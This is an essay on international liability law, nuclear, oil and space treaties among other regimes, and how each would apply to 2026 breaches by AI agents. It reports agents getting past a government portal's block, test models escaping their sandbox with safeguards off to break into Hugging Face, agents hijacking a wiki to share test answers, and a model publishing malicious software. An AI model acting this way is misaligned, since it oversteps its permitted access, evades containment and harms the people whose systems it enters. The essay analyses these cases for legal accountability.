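Spaceflight appears to be the only industry for which governments have agreed to pay first, without proof of fault, when a private company causes damage abroad. In the 1960s they also negotiated treaties on nuclear reactors and oil tankers, but those make the company pay first. Most legal proposals for AI would also make the company pay first. The main exception is for weapons, which companies build but armies use.

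### Nuclear reactors

Western European governments concluded the Paris Convention on nuclear liability in 1960, and the Vienna Convention, open to states worldwide, followed in 1963. Under both conventions, the company that operates a reactor is liable for nuclear damage, and victims need not show that anyone was careless. Suppose a defective valve fails in a reactor near a border and fallout ruins crops on the other side. The farmers can claim against the operator but cannot sue the valve's manufacturer, because the conventions channel all claims to the operator. The operator can recover the money from the manufacturer only if their contract expressly allows it.

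The farmers do not need their government to take up the case, as they would under the Liability Convention. But they normally have to sue in the country where the accident happened, and within a time limit. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026), a paper on cross-border damage by AI systems, reports that the Paris Convention generally allows ten years for property claims and, since its latest amendments, thirty for personal injury, because cancers can take decades to appear.

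The Vienna Convention calls the operator's liability "absolute", like that of a launching state, but allows the operator more defences. An operator owes nothing for damage directly caused by armed conflict. Tran seems to be mistaken in writing that the Paris Convention rejects this defence. The Convention's 2004 amendments removed the defence for exceptional natural disasters but kept the one for armed conflict.

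Operators must carry insurance or some other financial security. Tran reports that under the Paris Convention and a Brussels convention that supplements it, the operator's cover must be at least €700 million. Only after the operator has paid do public funds add at least €500 million and the member states jointly add another €300 million.

In the United States, the public share was at first much larger. According to Tran, American companies hesitated to build reactors because one accident could cost more than they owned, and insurers could not predict the losses. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined private insurance of $50 million to $65 million with a federal guarantee of up to $500 million. In 1975 Congress began to replace the guarantee with an industry pool. The operators of all large American reactors would now have to contribute to this pool after a serious accident, and the pool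 and the insurance together would provide roughly $16 billion. The Act still limits the industry's liability, which protects the companies if the very worst accident occurs.

Government liability coverage for a young industry can therefore be temporary. But the American nuclear pool works because dozens of reactors share the cost, and only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI systems.

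### Oil tankers

In March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and polluted the British and French coasts with crude oil. The ship was registered in Liberia, owned by a company in Bermuda and chartered by BP. If shipping law had made states liable, as space law does, the claim might have gone to Liberia, which had little to do with running the ship and could hardly have paid.

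In 1969 governments instead adopted a treaty that made the shipowner strictly liable. Its current version dates from 1992. The owner has a few defences, including war, sabotage by a third party and a government's failure to maintain a lighthouse. The owner of a ship carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo must be insured, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. The cap on liability rises with the size of the ship, but it does not apply if the owner caused the damage intentionally or recklessly.

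An international fund pays for damage above the ceiling, and countries can join a supplementary fund that pays more. The money comes from companies that receive oil by sea, so the oil industry bears the cost of a large spill and the flag state pays nothing.

The table shows who would bear a €2 billion loss under each set of rules. The nuclear figures are the treaty minimums. The oil figures are for a hypothetical spill from a very large tanker, with a victim state that belongs to both funds and an assumed exchange rate of €1.20 for the unit of account in which the treaties set their limits.

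| Loss of €2,000 million | Company and insurer | Industry funds | States | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling space object, before recourse | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Reactor accident | 700 | 0 | 800 | 500 |
| Oil spill | 108 | 792 | 0 | 1,100 |

When the tanker *Prestige* sank off Galicia in 2002, the supplementary fund did not exist yet, and the treaties capped compensation at about €172 million. Spanish courts later put the losses at more than €1.5 billion. The Bahamas, where the ship was registered, owed Spain nothing under the treaties.

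Governments made states liable for damage from space activities mainly because states ran almost all the launches when the Liability Convention was written. Companies already ran most tankers and many reactors, and they could buy insurance for ordinary accidents. In all three fields, the negotiators placed liability on whoever normally carried out the activity. By that reasoning, an AI company should pay for the damage its systems cause, and anyone who wants its home state to pay first needs a different argument.

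### A partial copy of Article VI on the seabed

Governments reused much of Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty once, in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The deep seabed, like outer space, belongs to no state, and private companies may mine it only if a state sponsors them. Article 139 makes states responsible for ensuring that seabed activities follow the convention, whether states or companies carry them out.

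The article adds an exception that Article VI lacks. A sponsoring state is not liable for damage caused by a company's breach if the state took all necessary and appropriate measures to make the company comply. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea confirmed that such a state owes nothing, even if the company cannot pay for all the damage. The judges recognised that victims might go uncompensated and suggested a trust fund.

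Nauru, a small island state that wanted to sponsor a mining company, prompted the case because it feared liabilities it could not afford. The exception protects states like Nauru, but it also protects rich states that could easily pay. It also leaves the victim to find out how well a foreign regulator did its work.

### The International Law Commission's answer

The International Law Commission began work on harm from lawful activities in 1978, the year Cosmos 954 fell. It had to decide whether a state should pay when a factory or reactor on its territory damaged another country, even if the state had broken no rule. After almost twenty years without agreement, the Commission split the subject in 1997 and dealt with prevention first.

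The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm, which are separate from its articles on state responsibility from the same year, give states a duty of due diligence. A state must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant cross-border harm from hazardous activities, or at least to minimise the risk. It must require prior authorisation for these activities, have the risk assessed and warn the states likely to be affected.

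The articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". A chemical spill clearly qualifies. An AI agent that copies confidential records from a foreign server probably does not. Lawyers could argue either way about an agent that shuts down a hospital's ventilators by sending commands over the internet.

In 2006 the Commission adopted eight principles on compensation. States should ensure that victims receive prompt and adequate compensation, including by making the operator liable without proof of fault. The operator should have insurance or other security, and industries should set up funds where appropriate. If these measures are not enough, the state should ensure that additional money is available. The principles are not binding and give little guidance on how much a state should add or how quickly.

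The Commission defined the operator as whoever is in command or control of the activity when the incident occurs. A reactor's operator is nearly always one company, but an AI agent's could be the developer that trained the model, the company that runs the agent or the customer who gave it a task. Each may have controlled only part of what the agent did.

These texts greatly weaken Canada's argument, made in its Cosmos 954 claim, that absolute liability had become a general principle for high-risk activities. Canada was right that governments often don't require proof of fault when an activity is dangerous enough. But it needed a principle that makes *states* pay, and the nuclear and oil treaties put liability first on companies, usually with a cap and compulsory insurance. The Commission worked on the subject for 28 years without endorsing anything like Canada's principle.

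Even treaties that make companies pay have often failed to take effect. In 2008, the legal scholar Noah Sachs counted more than a dozen civil liability treaties for cross-border environmental damage, few of which had entered into force (quoted in *War Torts*, Crootof's 2016 article on autonomous weapons).

Governments' response to Chernobyl is also strong evidence against Canada's argument. The Soviet Union belonged to neither nuclear convention when the reactor exploded in April 1986. Fallout reached much of Europe, and several governments compensated their own farmers, but none is known to have presented a formal claim to Moscow, even though the Soviet government had paid Canada for the debris of one small reactor five years earlier. Politics may partly explain the lack of claims, since governments with their own reactors had reason to avoid setting a precedent. That reluctance also suggests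 they did not want states to be automatically liable.

In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, an article on AI and international law, Chesterman (2021) also writes that treaties have imposed strict liability on states "in limited circumstances", and that for the most part states need only exercise due diligence.

### Autonomous weapons and "war torts"

The strongest case for holding states liable for harm caused by machines concerns weapons. Crootof defines an autonomous weapon as one that can independently select and engage targets, based on information it gathers and preprogrammed constraints. She imagines an armed vessel that patrols an area, misidentifies a cruise ship as a warship and sinks it.

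A war crime requires someone to have acted wilfully, which usually means intentionally or recklessly. If the engineers tested the vessel properly and its commander had no reason to expect the mistake, nobody has committed a war crime, even though everyone on the cruise ship died. Crootof opposes closing this gap by making negligence a war crime. She argues that lethal accidents are so common in war that almost every commander would become a war criminal, and the label would lose its force.

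She proposes a separate category, the "war tort", a serious violation of the law of armed conflict for which a state is liable. If a weapon causes such a violation, the state that fielded it pays, whether or not anyone was careless. It can defend itself by proving that the victim knowingly took an unreasonable risk.

Crootof prefers holding states liable rather than individuals, partly because states can afford to compensate victims. States also decide which weapons to buy and where to use them, so they are best placed to prevent accidents. She thinks the law of state responsibility already supports most of this, because a weapon's actions should count as those of the state that deploys it.

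She begins her argument for strict liability by noting that the families of the cruise passengers could hardly prove that anyone was at fault. A program may have millions of lines of code, and even its designers may be unable to explain why it fired.

She also argues that strict liability affects how many weapons a state deploys. Suppose a navy has 1,000 such vessels, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sinking a civilian ship in any year. The navy should expect one sinking per decade. Under a fault rule, it pays nothing if it took reasonable care with each vessel, but under strict liability it pays for every sinking, so doubling the fleet doubles the expected bill. Crootof adds that a state liable for hacked weapons has more reason to secure them or to use fewer.

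Crootof bases her argument for strict liability on domestic rules about dangerous animals, hazardous activities and defective products, rather than on the Liability Convention, the obvious international precedent. Under the Convention, a launching state must pay even when nobody has broken a rule. Crootof would make a state pay for a violation by its weapon, which is a form of state responsibility because the weapon's conduct is attributed to the state.

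Her trigger therefore resembles crossing a red line, since in both cases a machine does something the law forbids. It also shows why a prohibition's wording matters, because some rules of armed conflict depend on what the attacker expected or intended. The rule of proportionality, for example, compares the civilian harm an attacker expects with the expected military advantage. If a fault in the guidance software sends a missile into a school, the state could say that it never attacked the school and so broke no rule. The victims would then have to argue about somebody's state of mind, which strict liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

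Crootof's best evidence that states might accept her idea is the US settlement over Iran Air Flight 655. In July 1988 the *USS Vincennes* shot down the airliner over the Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had labelled the plane a fighter, and the crew authorised it to fire. Iran sued in the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting fault.

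She concludes that governments object less to paying than to accepting moral blame. The Cosmos 954 settlement is consistent with this, because the Soviet Union paid without admitting liability. But both governments negotiated the amount and could have refused to pay. A voluntary payment after one disaster is much weaker evidence that a government would promise in advance to pay for all future ones. The *Vincennes* is also an imperfect example of machine error, because people made the final decision.

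Crootof tries to explain why states would make such a promise when they have refused to do so for pollution. If states create no liability for themselves, she expects public anger after a massacre by a machine to push courts to stretch criminal law to cover individual soldiers and officials. She reasons that governments should prefer to pay. Ten years later, governments have not acted on this reasoning, and the weapons talks have produced only an agreement to continue them.

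Her procedural proposals would fix a weakness in the space regime, where a government can drop its citizens' claims for political reasons. Independent "International Representative Plaintiffs" would decide whether to sue a state on behalf of the people it had harmed. She also prefers a specialised tribunal to the International Court of Justice, because only 72 of the 193 UN members had accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction when she wrote.

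The proposal does not extend easily to private AI. Crootof limits strict liability to autonomous weapons because they act independently and are designed to kill. A coding agent also acts independently, but it isn't designed to kill, and no government deployed it. Her reasons for holding the state liable apply much better to a police force that runs prohibited surveillance software than to a company that sells software abroad.

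### Due diligence for private systems

Chesterman finds that existing law places few duties on the home states of private AI systems. A state is responsible for an AI system that its agencies use, or that contractors use when exercising governmental authority, even if the system exceeds its instructions. If a private company's system pollutes a foreign river or seizes another country's military equipment, the home state's only duties are to exercise due diligence to prevent the harm and to warn the affected countries.

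Chesterman calls the Liability Convention "an interesting model" but does not say how it would work for AI. No published proposal appears to apply Article VI or the Convention to AI companies, so that a company's home state would have to pay first, without proof of fault. The space treaties are half a century old, so some lawyers have almost certainly considered the idea. Some may have rejected it because states would never agree, or because few AI accidents resemble a satellite falling to Earth.

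Chesterman proposes an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to enforce a few red lines. One of them would require states to prevent anyone from deploying an AI system that can't be traced to an owner, operator or manufacturer. He compares this to the transponders that identify aircraft. He thinks a register of every system would be unworkable, but systems could carry a digital signature that nobody may remove.

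Any liability rule for AI agents would need a way to identify an agent's operator. Canada could claim compensation for Cosmos 954 because it knew the satellite was Soviet. If a hospital finds an unknown agent in its network, no government will accept its claim until someone identifies the agent's operator.

Liability could also make tracing harder. Chesterman notes in a footnote that states resisted an international database of nuclear materials, partly because they feared being held responsible if terrorists used material that came from them. A government that had to pay for harm caused by any AI agent traced to its companies would have the same reason to oppose a good tracing system. It might also delay reporting an accident if it thought nobody would identify the source, as Chesterman expects some states to do anyway.

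### Public money for private risk

Tran's paper, published in January 2026, raises the main political objection to state liability for AI. Most AI developers are for-profit companies. If governments pay for the damage while shareholders keep the profits, the public subsidises the industry. The companies may also take more risks because someone else bears the losses, which economists call moral hazard. Tran fears that governments would then compete to attract AI companies by weakening their rules.

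Tran does not object to compensation without fault. The paper cites the international schemes that compensated people injured by Covid-19 vaccines without requiring them to prove that a manufacturer was careless. Public money made sense there because vaccination protected everyone and delays led to deaths. Tran thinks few AI products have a comparable case for public funding, although the case is stronger when a government deploys a system itself or develops it with a company.

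The paper suggests that an AI regime would probably combine strict liability with insurance, pooled funds and some sharing of risk between countries, much as the nuclear conventions do, but it does not propose a specific scheme. Victims would not have to prove fault to be paid, because they can rarely show how an opaque system went wrong. The company would pay first, and any public guarantee would come last.

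Tran also sees a serious difficulty in channelling claims to one company. In one of the paper's examples, a firm in South-East Asia builds a medical chatbot on an openly available American model, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice. The local firm chose to offer medical advice, so it is the natural defendant, but it may have few assets and no insurance. The American developer could probably pay, but it did not build the chatbot and may never have heard of it. This problem rarely arises with nuclear reactors, because the company that controls the plant is usually large enough to insure it.

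The objection that state liability subsidizes companies is strong when a state guarantee protects the company, as the US government's layer of liability cover for launches does. It is weaker when the state must compensate a foreign victim and can recover the money from the company. Suppose an AI agent destroys equipment and records worth €300 million in another country's public hospitals, and the company that ran it has €100 million in assets and insurance. If the home state is liable and has full recourse against the company, it pays the hospitals €300 million and recovers €100 million, leaving its taxpayers with a €200 million loss. Without state liability, the hospitals recover at most €100 million, and the taxpayers who fund them bear the remaining loss of at least €200 million.

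The public pays the same amount in both cases, but a different country's public pays in each. It seems fairer for the public that taxes the company and elects the government that regulates it to pay. Moral hazard need not increase, because the company loses its €100 million in both cases. It would increase if the government decided to recover only part of what the company could pay.

Tran's objection still has force here, because France and Britain already limit what they recover from space companies. A government that wanted to keep its AI companies from moving abroad would face pressure to do the same. State liability would then become the subsidy Tran describes, even if the treaty let the state recover everything.

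### Strict liability for the developer

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, would place liability on the company that develops the AI system. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that American courts could treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. The developer would then have to compensate people its system harmed, even if it had been careful. He thinks that under a fault rule, courts would look for a particular precaution the company should have taken and would seldom ask whether it should have built the system at all.

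He recognises that no company could pay for a catastrophe, so the threat of liability for one deters very little. He therefore proposes that if a system causes a smaller accident that reveals the larger danger, the court should add punitive damages for the catastrophe the company risked.

Suppose a company worth €20 billion releases a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a loss of €1 trillion. The expected loss is €1 billion. Since the company can never pay more than €20 billion, its own expected payment is only €20 million, which leaves €980 million of risk to everyone else. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that a smaller accident reveals the danger first, damages of €9.8 billion after that accident would make the company bear the missing €980 million in advance. This result depends almost entirely on the 1 in 1,000 estimate, which no court could establish with any confidence.

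In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published a model bill that also places strict liability on the developer. The bill has no legal force until a legislature adopts it. Its advantage over Weil's appeal to the courts is that companies can learn from a statute, before any accident, that they will be liable, while a court cannot rule until somebody sues.

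Developer liability largely avoids Tran's objection, since the company's owners and insurers pay. It also gives the company a direct reason to be careful, without relying on a government to pass the cost on. For a foreign victim, though, it may be worth much less than a claim against a state. The damaged hospitals would have to sue an American company in an American court, or win at home and then persuade an American court to enforce the judgment. If the company went bankrupt first, the hospitals would bear any losses its insurance did not cover.

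## The 2026 AI breaches tested against the Liability Convention

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. If the 1972 Liability Convention applied to AI, Australia could claim against the United States without proving that anyone had been careless. Australia would find it much harder to prove damage, since the agent only read some files and wrote at least one small one.

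### The Medicare portal

In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried the statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare. The portal blocked some of its requests, but early on 19 June, Canberra time, the agent got around the block and retrieved both public and non-public files.

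OpenAI discovered the breach around 11 August, while reviewing old tests and training runs for misbehaviour by its agents. On 10 September it emailed an address Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. The email came 84 days after the breach, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), and 30 days after OpenAI learned of it. The company said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Services Australia's staff found the email the next afternoon, and the news reached the prime minister's office about a week later.

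Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. It may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). His deputy, Richard Marles, called the incident very serious but its impact "relatively minor". The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026) reported that Marles also said the agent had behaved like any member of the public on three other government sites. By October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state sites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

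On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). A government task force was also reviewing the breach, and on 10 November the government accepted all 18 of its recommendations. The government plans a new AI regulator and mandatory reporting of such incidents. OpenAI will probably face no consequences for the June breach, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a digest of Australian press reports.

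### The claim against the United States

Under the Convention, Australia would first have to identify a launching state. The nearest equivalent is the home state, which here is the United States, because OpenAI developed the agent, ran it and set its task. Few cases would be this simple. If an Australian university had rented the agent from OpenAI and a data centre in Norway had hosted it, the United States, Norway and Australia itself could have argued about which of them had launched it. Even in the Medicare case, a second state might be liable if OpenAI's servers were in another country, since the Convention also makes a country liable for launches from its territory. Australia could still claim the full amount from the United States.

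Canada could identify the liable state just as easily in 1978, because Cosmos 954 belonged to the Soviet navy. Unlike the Soviet Union, though, the United States would be paying for the actions of a company, which did not know what its agent had done until August.

The portal runs on a computer on the ground, so the natural analogy is Article II, under which the claimant need not prove fault. Kwon's admission that the company's response "was not good enough" would therefore not strengthen the claim.

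Causation would be easy to prove, but only because OpenAI told Australia what had happened. In an email, OpenAI said that one of its models had got into the server, listed what the model had read and written, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. OpenAI had said nothing for 84 days, but its first message included useful details. In Canada's case, the Soviet ambassador acknowledged the satellite on the day it fell, but his embassy took 127 days to send useful details about the reactor.

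Canada could have identified the satellite without Soviet help because American trackers had followed it and one fragment had Cyrillic lettering. Australia had no comparable evidence. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not sent its email. The Convention would not have required the company or its government to send that email or keep the records behind it.

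The delay would not bar Australia's claim, because a claimant that did not know the facts has a year from when it learned them or reasonably should have. Australia could therefore claim until September 2027. The United States might reply that Services Australia should have noticed an intruder in June 2026, so a cautious lawyer would file by 18 June 2027.

### Whether the agent damaged anything

The Convention's 1972 definition of damage covers death, injury, other harm to health, and loss of or damage to property. The agent hurt nobody, and the files it read stayed where they were, so Australia lost no property. It lost the confidentiality of some aggregate statistics and internal file names, which the definition does not mention. If the agent had copied patient records, the breach would have been far worse. Australia would still have had almost the same legal problem, because it would have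 had to argue that the patients' distress was harm to their health.

Altering data comes closer to damaging property. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had created a small test file on the server and read it back, and Albanese said it had written files there. But a server with an extra file works as well as before, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had deleted anything. Australia would have a much better case if the agent had erased the statistics, although the United States could still argue that "property" meant physical things in 1972, and that a backup had restored the data.

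Australia's best option would be to borrow Canada's argument that land is damaged when people can no longer use it as before. Similarly, a server that has carried out a stranger's instructions can't be used as before until somebody has checked it. By the reasoning of Schwartz and Berlin's minefield example, the United States would owe Australia the cost of examining the portal, even if the examination found nothing.

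This argument is respectable because intruders often leave themselves a way back in, and Australia had no reason to take OpenAI's word that this one had not. But it is weaker than Canada's. Some of the fragments in northern Canada could kill people, while the portal held non-sensitive statistics and researchers presumably kept using it all summer. A Claims Commission that kept to the 1972 wording would probably reject the claim.

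Yet the agent would clearly have crossed a red line if states had agreed on one. The list of red lines that Stuart Russell and his co-authors drew up for the World Economic Forum includes breaking into computer systems, and this agent did so after the site had rejected its request. Australia's most natural complaint would be the one Canada made about "the mere fact of the trespass", although that was the weakest part of Canada's case.

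### How much Australia could recover

If a commission accepted that the server counted as damaged until somebody had checked it, Australia could claim the cost of checking as mitigation, as Canada did for its search. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, helped with the forensic investigation. Services Australia's analysts worked on it overnight, in an operations centre that runs around the clock anyway.

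The table divides an invented total of A$1.7 million. The last column uses Canada's method, in which a state claims only expenses it would not otherwise have incurred.

| Expense | Cost (A$) | Claimable (A$) |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries of existing security staff | 400,000 | 0 |
| Overtime and outside specialists | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Checking other sites the agents visited | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Repairing the weakness the agent used | 50,000 | 0 |
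| Moving the statistics to a newer platform | 600,000 | 0 |
| Task force and policy review | 300,000 | 0 |
| Total | 1,700,000 | 350,000 |

Australia could not claim for the repair, because the weakness existed before the hack and the Convention only restores the victim's earlier position. It could not claim for the new platform for the same reason. The hacked portal was a legacy system, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and the minister responsible has asked for its data to go to the government's better-protected site, which would leave Australia better off than it was in June. Australia also could not claim for a task force that rethinks national policy, because that is too far removed from one stray file.

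On these figures, Australia could claim about 21% of what it spent, whereas Canada claimed 43%. If Australia settled for half of its claim, as Canada did, it would get A$175,000. OpenAI says it spends more than US$500,000 (about A$717,000) a day searching its own records for similar incidents.

Australia would get nothing for the 84-day delay, although Albanese complained about it more than about the files. The Convention compensates for damage, and there is no sign that the delay caused any. So far only the company has apologised. A state that has broken an international rule may owe an apology even when it owes no money, but Australia would first need to identify a rule that the United States had broken.

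### Weak security as a defence

The United States would probably point out that the portal was old, that it could be made to carry out a stranger's instructions without a password, and that nobody in Canberra noticed when this happened. Albanese himself wanted to know why government systems had failed to detect the breach. At the hearing, Kwon suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites.

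Under Article VI of the Convention, none of this would reduce the compensation unless it amounted to gross negligence by the claimant. Running an old server for non-sensitive statistics looks like ordinary carelessness at most, and the server rejected the agent's first requests. Leaving OpenAI's email unread for a day and a half did no harm, since the agent had finished months earlier. The defence would have been stronger if the agency had read the warning, left the weakness unfixed and then suffered a second intrusion.

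The defence did not matter in 1978, because people on the ground can do almost nothing to protect a field from a falling satellite. Computer owners can do a great deal to protect their systems, which is a reason to doubt that the space rule should apply to them unchanged.

### An American victim

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, had far more cause for complaint than Services Australia. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face's live systems to look for information that would help them with the test. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), an analysis for lawyers, reports that they took roughly 17,000 actions in under two days.

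Under the Convention, Hugging Face would probably have no claim, because Article VII excludes nationals of the launching state. A company normally has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated, and Hugging Face is incorporated in the United States. Its founders' French nationality makes no difference. In 1970 the International Court of Justice refused to let Belgium claim on behalf of Belgian shareholders in Barcelona Traction, a Canadian company. France could claim only for property belonging to French people or companies, such as a French customer's data.

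The same intrusion could therefore support a claim for someone it barely affected but not for its main victim. SoylentNews (2026), reposting an article from The Register, reports that the agent also got into four accounts on four other services. If one of the account holders was Canadian, Canada could present a claim for that account.

A customer of the cloud company Modal, one of those services, had left a tool open to anyone on the internet, and the agent used it in the attack. This might count as gross negligence, but Article VI covers only negligence by the claimant state or the people it represents. If the customer was German, the United States could cite the customer's carelessness in defending against a claim by Germany, but not against one by France.

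Unlike Services Australia, Hugging Face noticed the attack, and it announced it on 16 July. But its forensic work did not show whose models were responsible, and it found out only when OpenAI came forward days later. This delay would not cost a foreign victim its claim, because the one-year limit can also run from the day the victim identifies the liable state. But if the developer never comes forward, the victim may have nobody to claim against.

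The May incident at a German wiki is a better test of the Convention. OpenAI's agents took over the site and used it to share test answers, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. OpenAI did not disclose this until outside researchers found out. The victim was foreign and temporarily could not use its site as before. Germany could therefore make Canada's argument more convincingly than Australia could, though it would still have to persuade a commission that a website is property.

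### Fifteen systems and several governments

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. It blamed a configuration error that left the test environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access. It disclosed a fourth breach in September. The Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package published by one of the models ran on 15 systems.

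The package raises a question of causation that a falling satellite does not, because someone else's computer had to download it first. The download should not break the chain of causation, since programmers routinely download shared packages and this one did its damage because a model had made it malicious. But security companies also deliberately run suspicious software on isolated machines to see what it does. If any of the 15 systems were such machines, their owners suffered no damage.

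Suppose that six of the systems were in the United States, four in Germany, three in Japan and two in Brazil, and that each belonged to a local company and cost €20,000 to clean. The six American companies would have no claim. Germany could claim €80,000, Japan €60,000 and Brazil €40,000. The three governments could bring their claims before one commission, but each would first have to decide whether its claim was worth a diplomatic dispute with Washington. Probably none would bother, just as no government has made a formal claim over a small piece of SpaceX debris. The Convention has no equivalent of a class action, so when a breach causes a small loss to each of many victims in different countries, most will get nothing.

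Many victims would not even know that they had a claim.

| Event | Did the victim notice unaided? | Who identified the source |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 954 | No, the United States had warned Canada | American trackers, then the Soviet Union |
| Medicare portal | No | OpenAI, 84 days after the breach |
| Hugging Face | Yes | OpenAI, days after Hugging Face's announcement |
| Anthropic's first three breaches | Two of the three organisations did not | Anthropic, when it reviewed its own tests |

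In all three AI cases, the developer supplied the identification when it faced little risk of paying. A company might not be as forthcoming if each disclosure started a claim against its government, which would then want the company to reimburse it.

### Sovereignty and due diligence

Because the 1972 rules do not apply to AI, Australia must base any claim against the United States on general international law. It could first argue that the breach violated its sovereignty. Tsvetelina van Benthem's *Two nodes of interaction* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) takes the tests for this from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study by legal experts of how existing law applies to cyber operations. Under these tests, a state violates another's sovereignty if it infringes the other's territorial integrity or interferes with its inherently governmental functions. Some governments, including Britain's, doubt that any such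 rule applies to cyber operations.

Even if the rule exists, the Medicare breach fits it poorly. The agent did not break the server or stop Services Australia from doing its work. More importantly, the rule binds states, and OpenAI's conduct does not count as conduct of the United States. Van Benthem describes the 2026 incidents as matters between companies, or between companies and governments. She asks what would happen if a state's own AI system interfered with another state without its operators' knowledge. A private breach would raise the same question if AI had an equivalent of Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty.

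Australia could instead accuse the United States of failing in its duty of due diligence. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, about mines in Albanian waters that damaged two British warships, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory to violate other states' rights. The US government has said it sees no general duty of this kind in international law. Even if it accepted the duty, it could say it had no way of knowing in June about a breach that OpenAI itself discovered only in August.

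That answer will be weaker next time. The FBI director has called autonomous attacks "the new frontier", and President Trump has resisted calls for greater oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026). If an American company's agent breaks into another Australian site in 2027, Australia can argue that the US government knew about the danger and did too little. Australia would still have to show what reasonable regulation would have looked like.

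Albanese took his complaint about the Medicare breach to Altman. It is unclear whether Australia has also asked the US government for anything.

### Prosecuting or suing OpenAI

Australia's own criminal law, which prohibits unauthorised access to restricted data, gives it more grounds to act. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, thinks the country "ought to be prosecuting the company", according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in the same article, calls AI agents "a poor fit" for such offences. The agent cannot legally intend anything, so a prosecutor would have to prove the company's intention or knowledge, and the company says it never wanted the agent to do this.

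Nobody had tested the point by 10 November. The Australian Federal Police had told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics adds that the agent broke no current law, but gives no source. In September, Marles said the breach raised questions about whether the agent had broken the law.

American law has the same difficulty. The main hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in and that Congress may need to act. The headline of Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) summarises an appeals court's view that an AI agent cannot violate hacking law but its user might. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*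 that lawmakers and lawyers are also considering consumer-protection rules and new federal legislation.

Mondaq's analysis is more optimistic about a clause that covers reckless damage, and suggests that a company could be liable if it deliberately switched off a model's safeguards and left the model connected to an outside network. This seems to overstate the clause's reach, because the access must still be intentional even if the damage is only reckless.

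The Act also lets victims, including government bodies, sue. Its definition of loss is broader than the Liability Convention's definition of damage because it includes the reasonable cost of responding to a breach and assessing the harm. Services Australia's forensic bill would qualify. But a civil claim also requires a violation of the Act, so the question of intent arises again, and the Act expressly rules out claims for negligently designed software.

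This leaves an ordinary negligence claim, in which Services Australia would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. Walsh says that the company could have prevented the hacks by disconnecting its computers from the internet. OpenAI might answer that an agent cannot research public spending online without a connection, and that nobody expected it to break in. Khaleej Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) reports that Ryan Calo, an American law professor, told AFP that such incidents should be easier to foresee now that they have begun to happen. But the Medicare breach came a month before the Hugging Face attack. Australia would want to know what OpenAI had learned by June about its agents' activities on the German wiki in May, and OpenAI holds those records. Courts are also often reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in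 negligence, and the cost of a forensic investigation may count as one.

Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told the Los Angeles Times that an AI company might be like someone who owns a tiger and does not lock the cage. The comparison supports a stricter rule than he seems to intend, because in many common-law countries the owner of an escaped tiger has to pay for the harm it does even if the cage was locked.

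Australia's planned reforms stop short of that. The review proposed making it an offence for a company to develop a harmful AI model without taking reasonable measures to prevent the harm, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which relays a BBC report. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company's precautions were inadequate, but no longer that it intended a break-in. Companies would also have to report incidents, which is now voluntary, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

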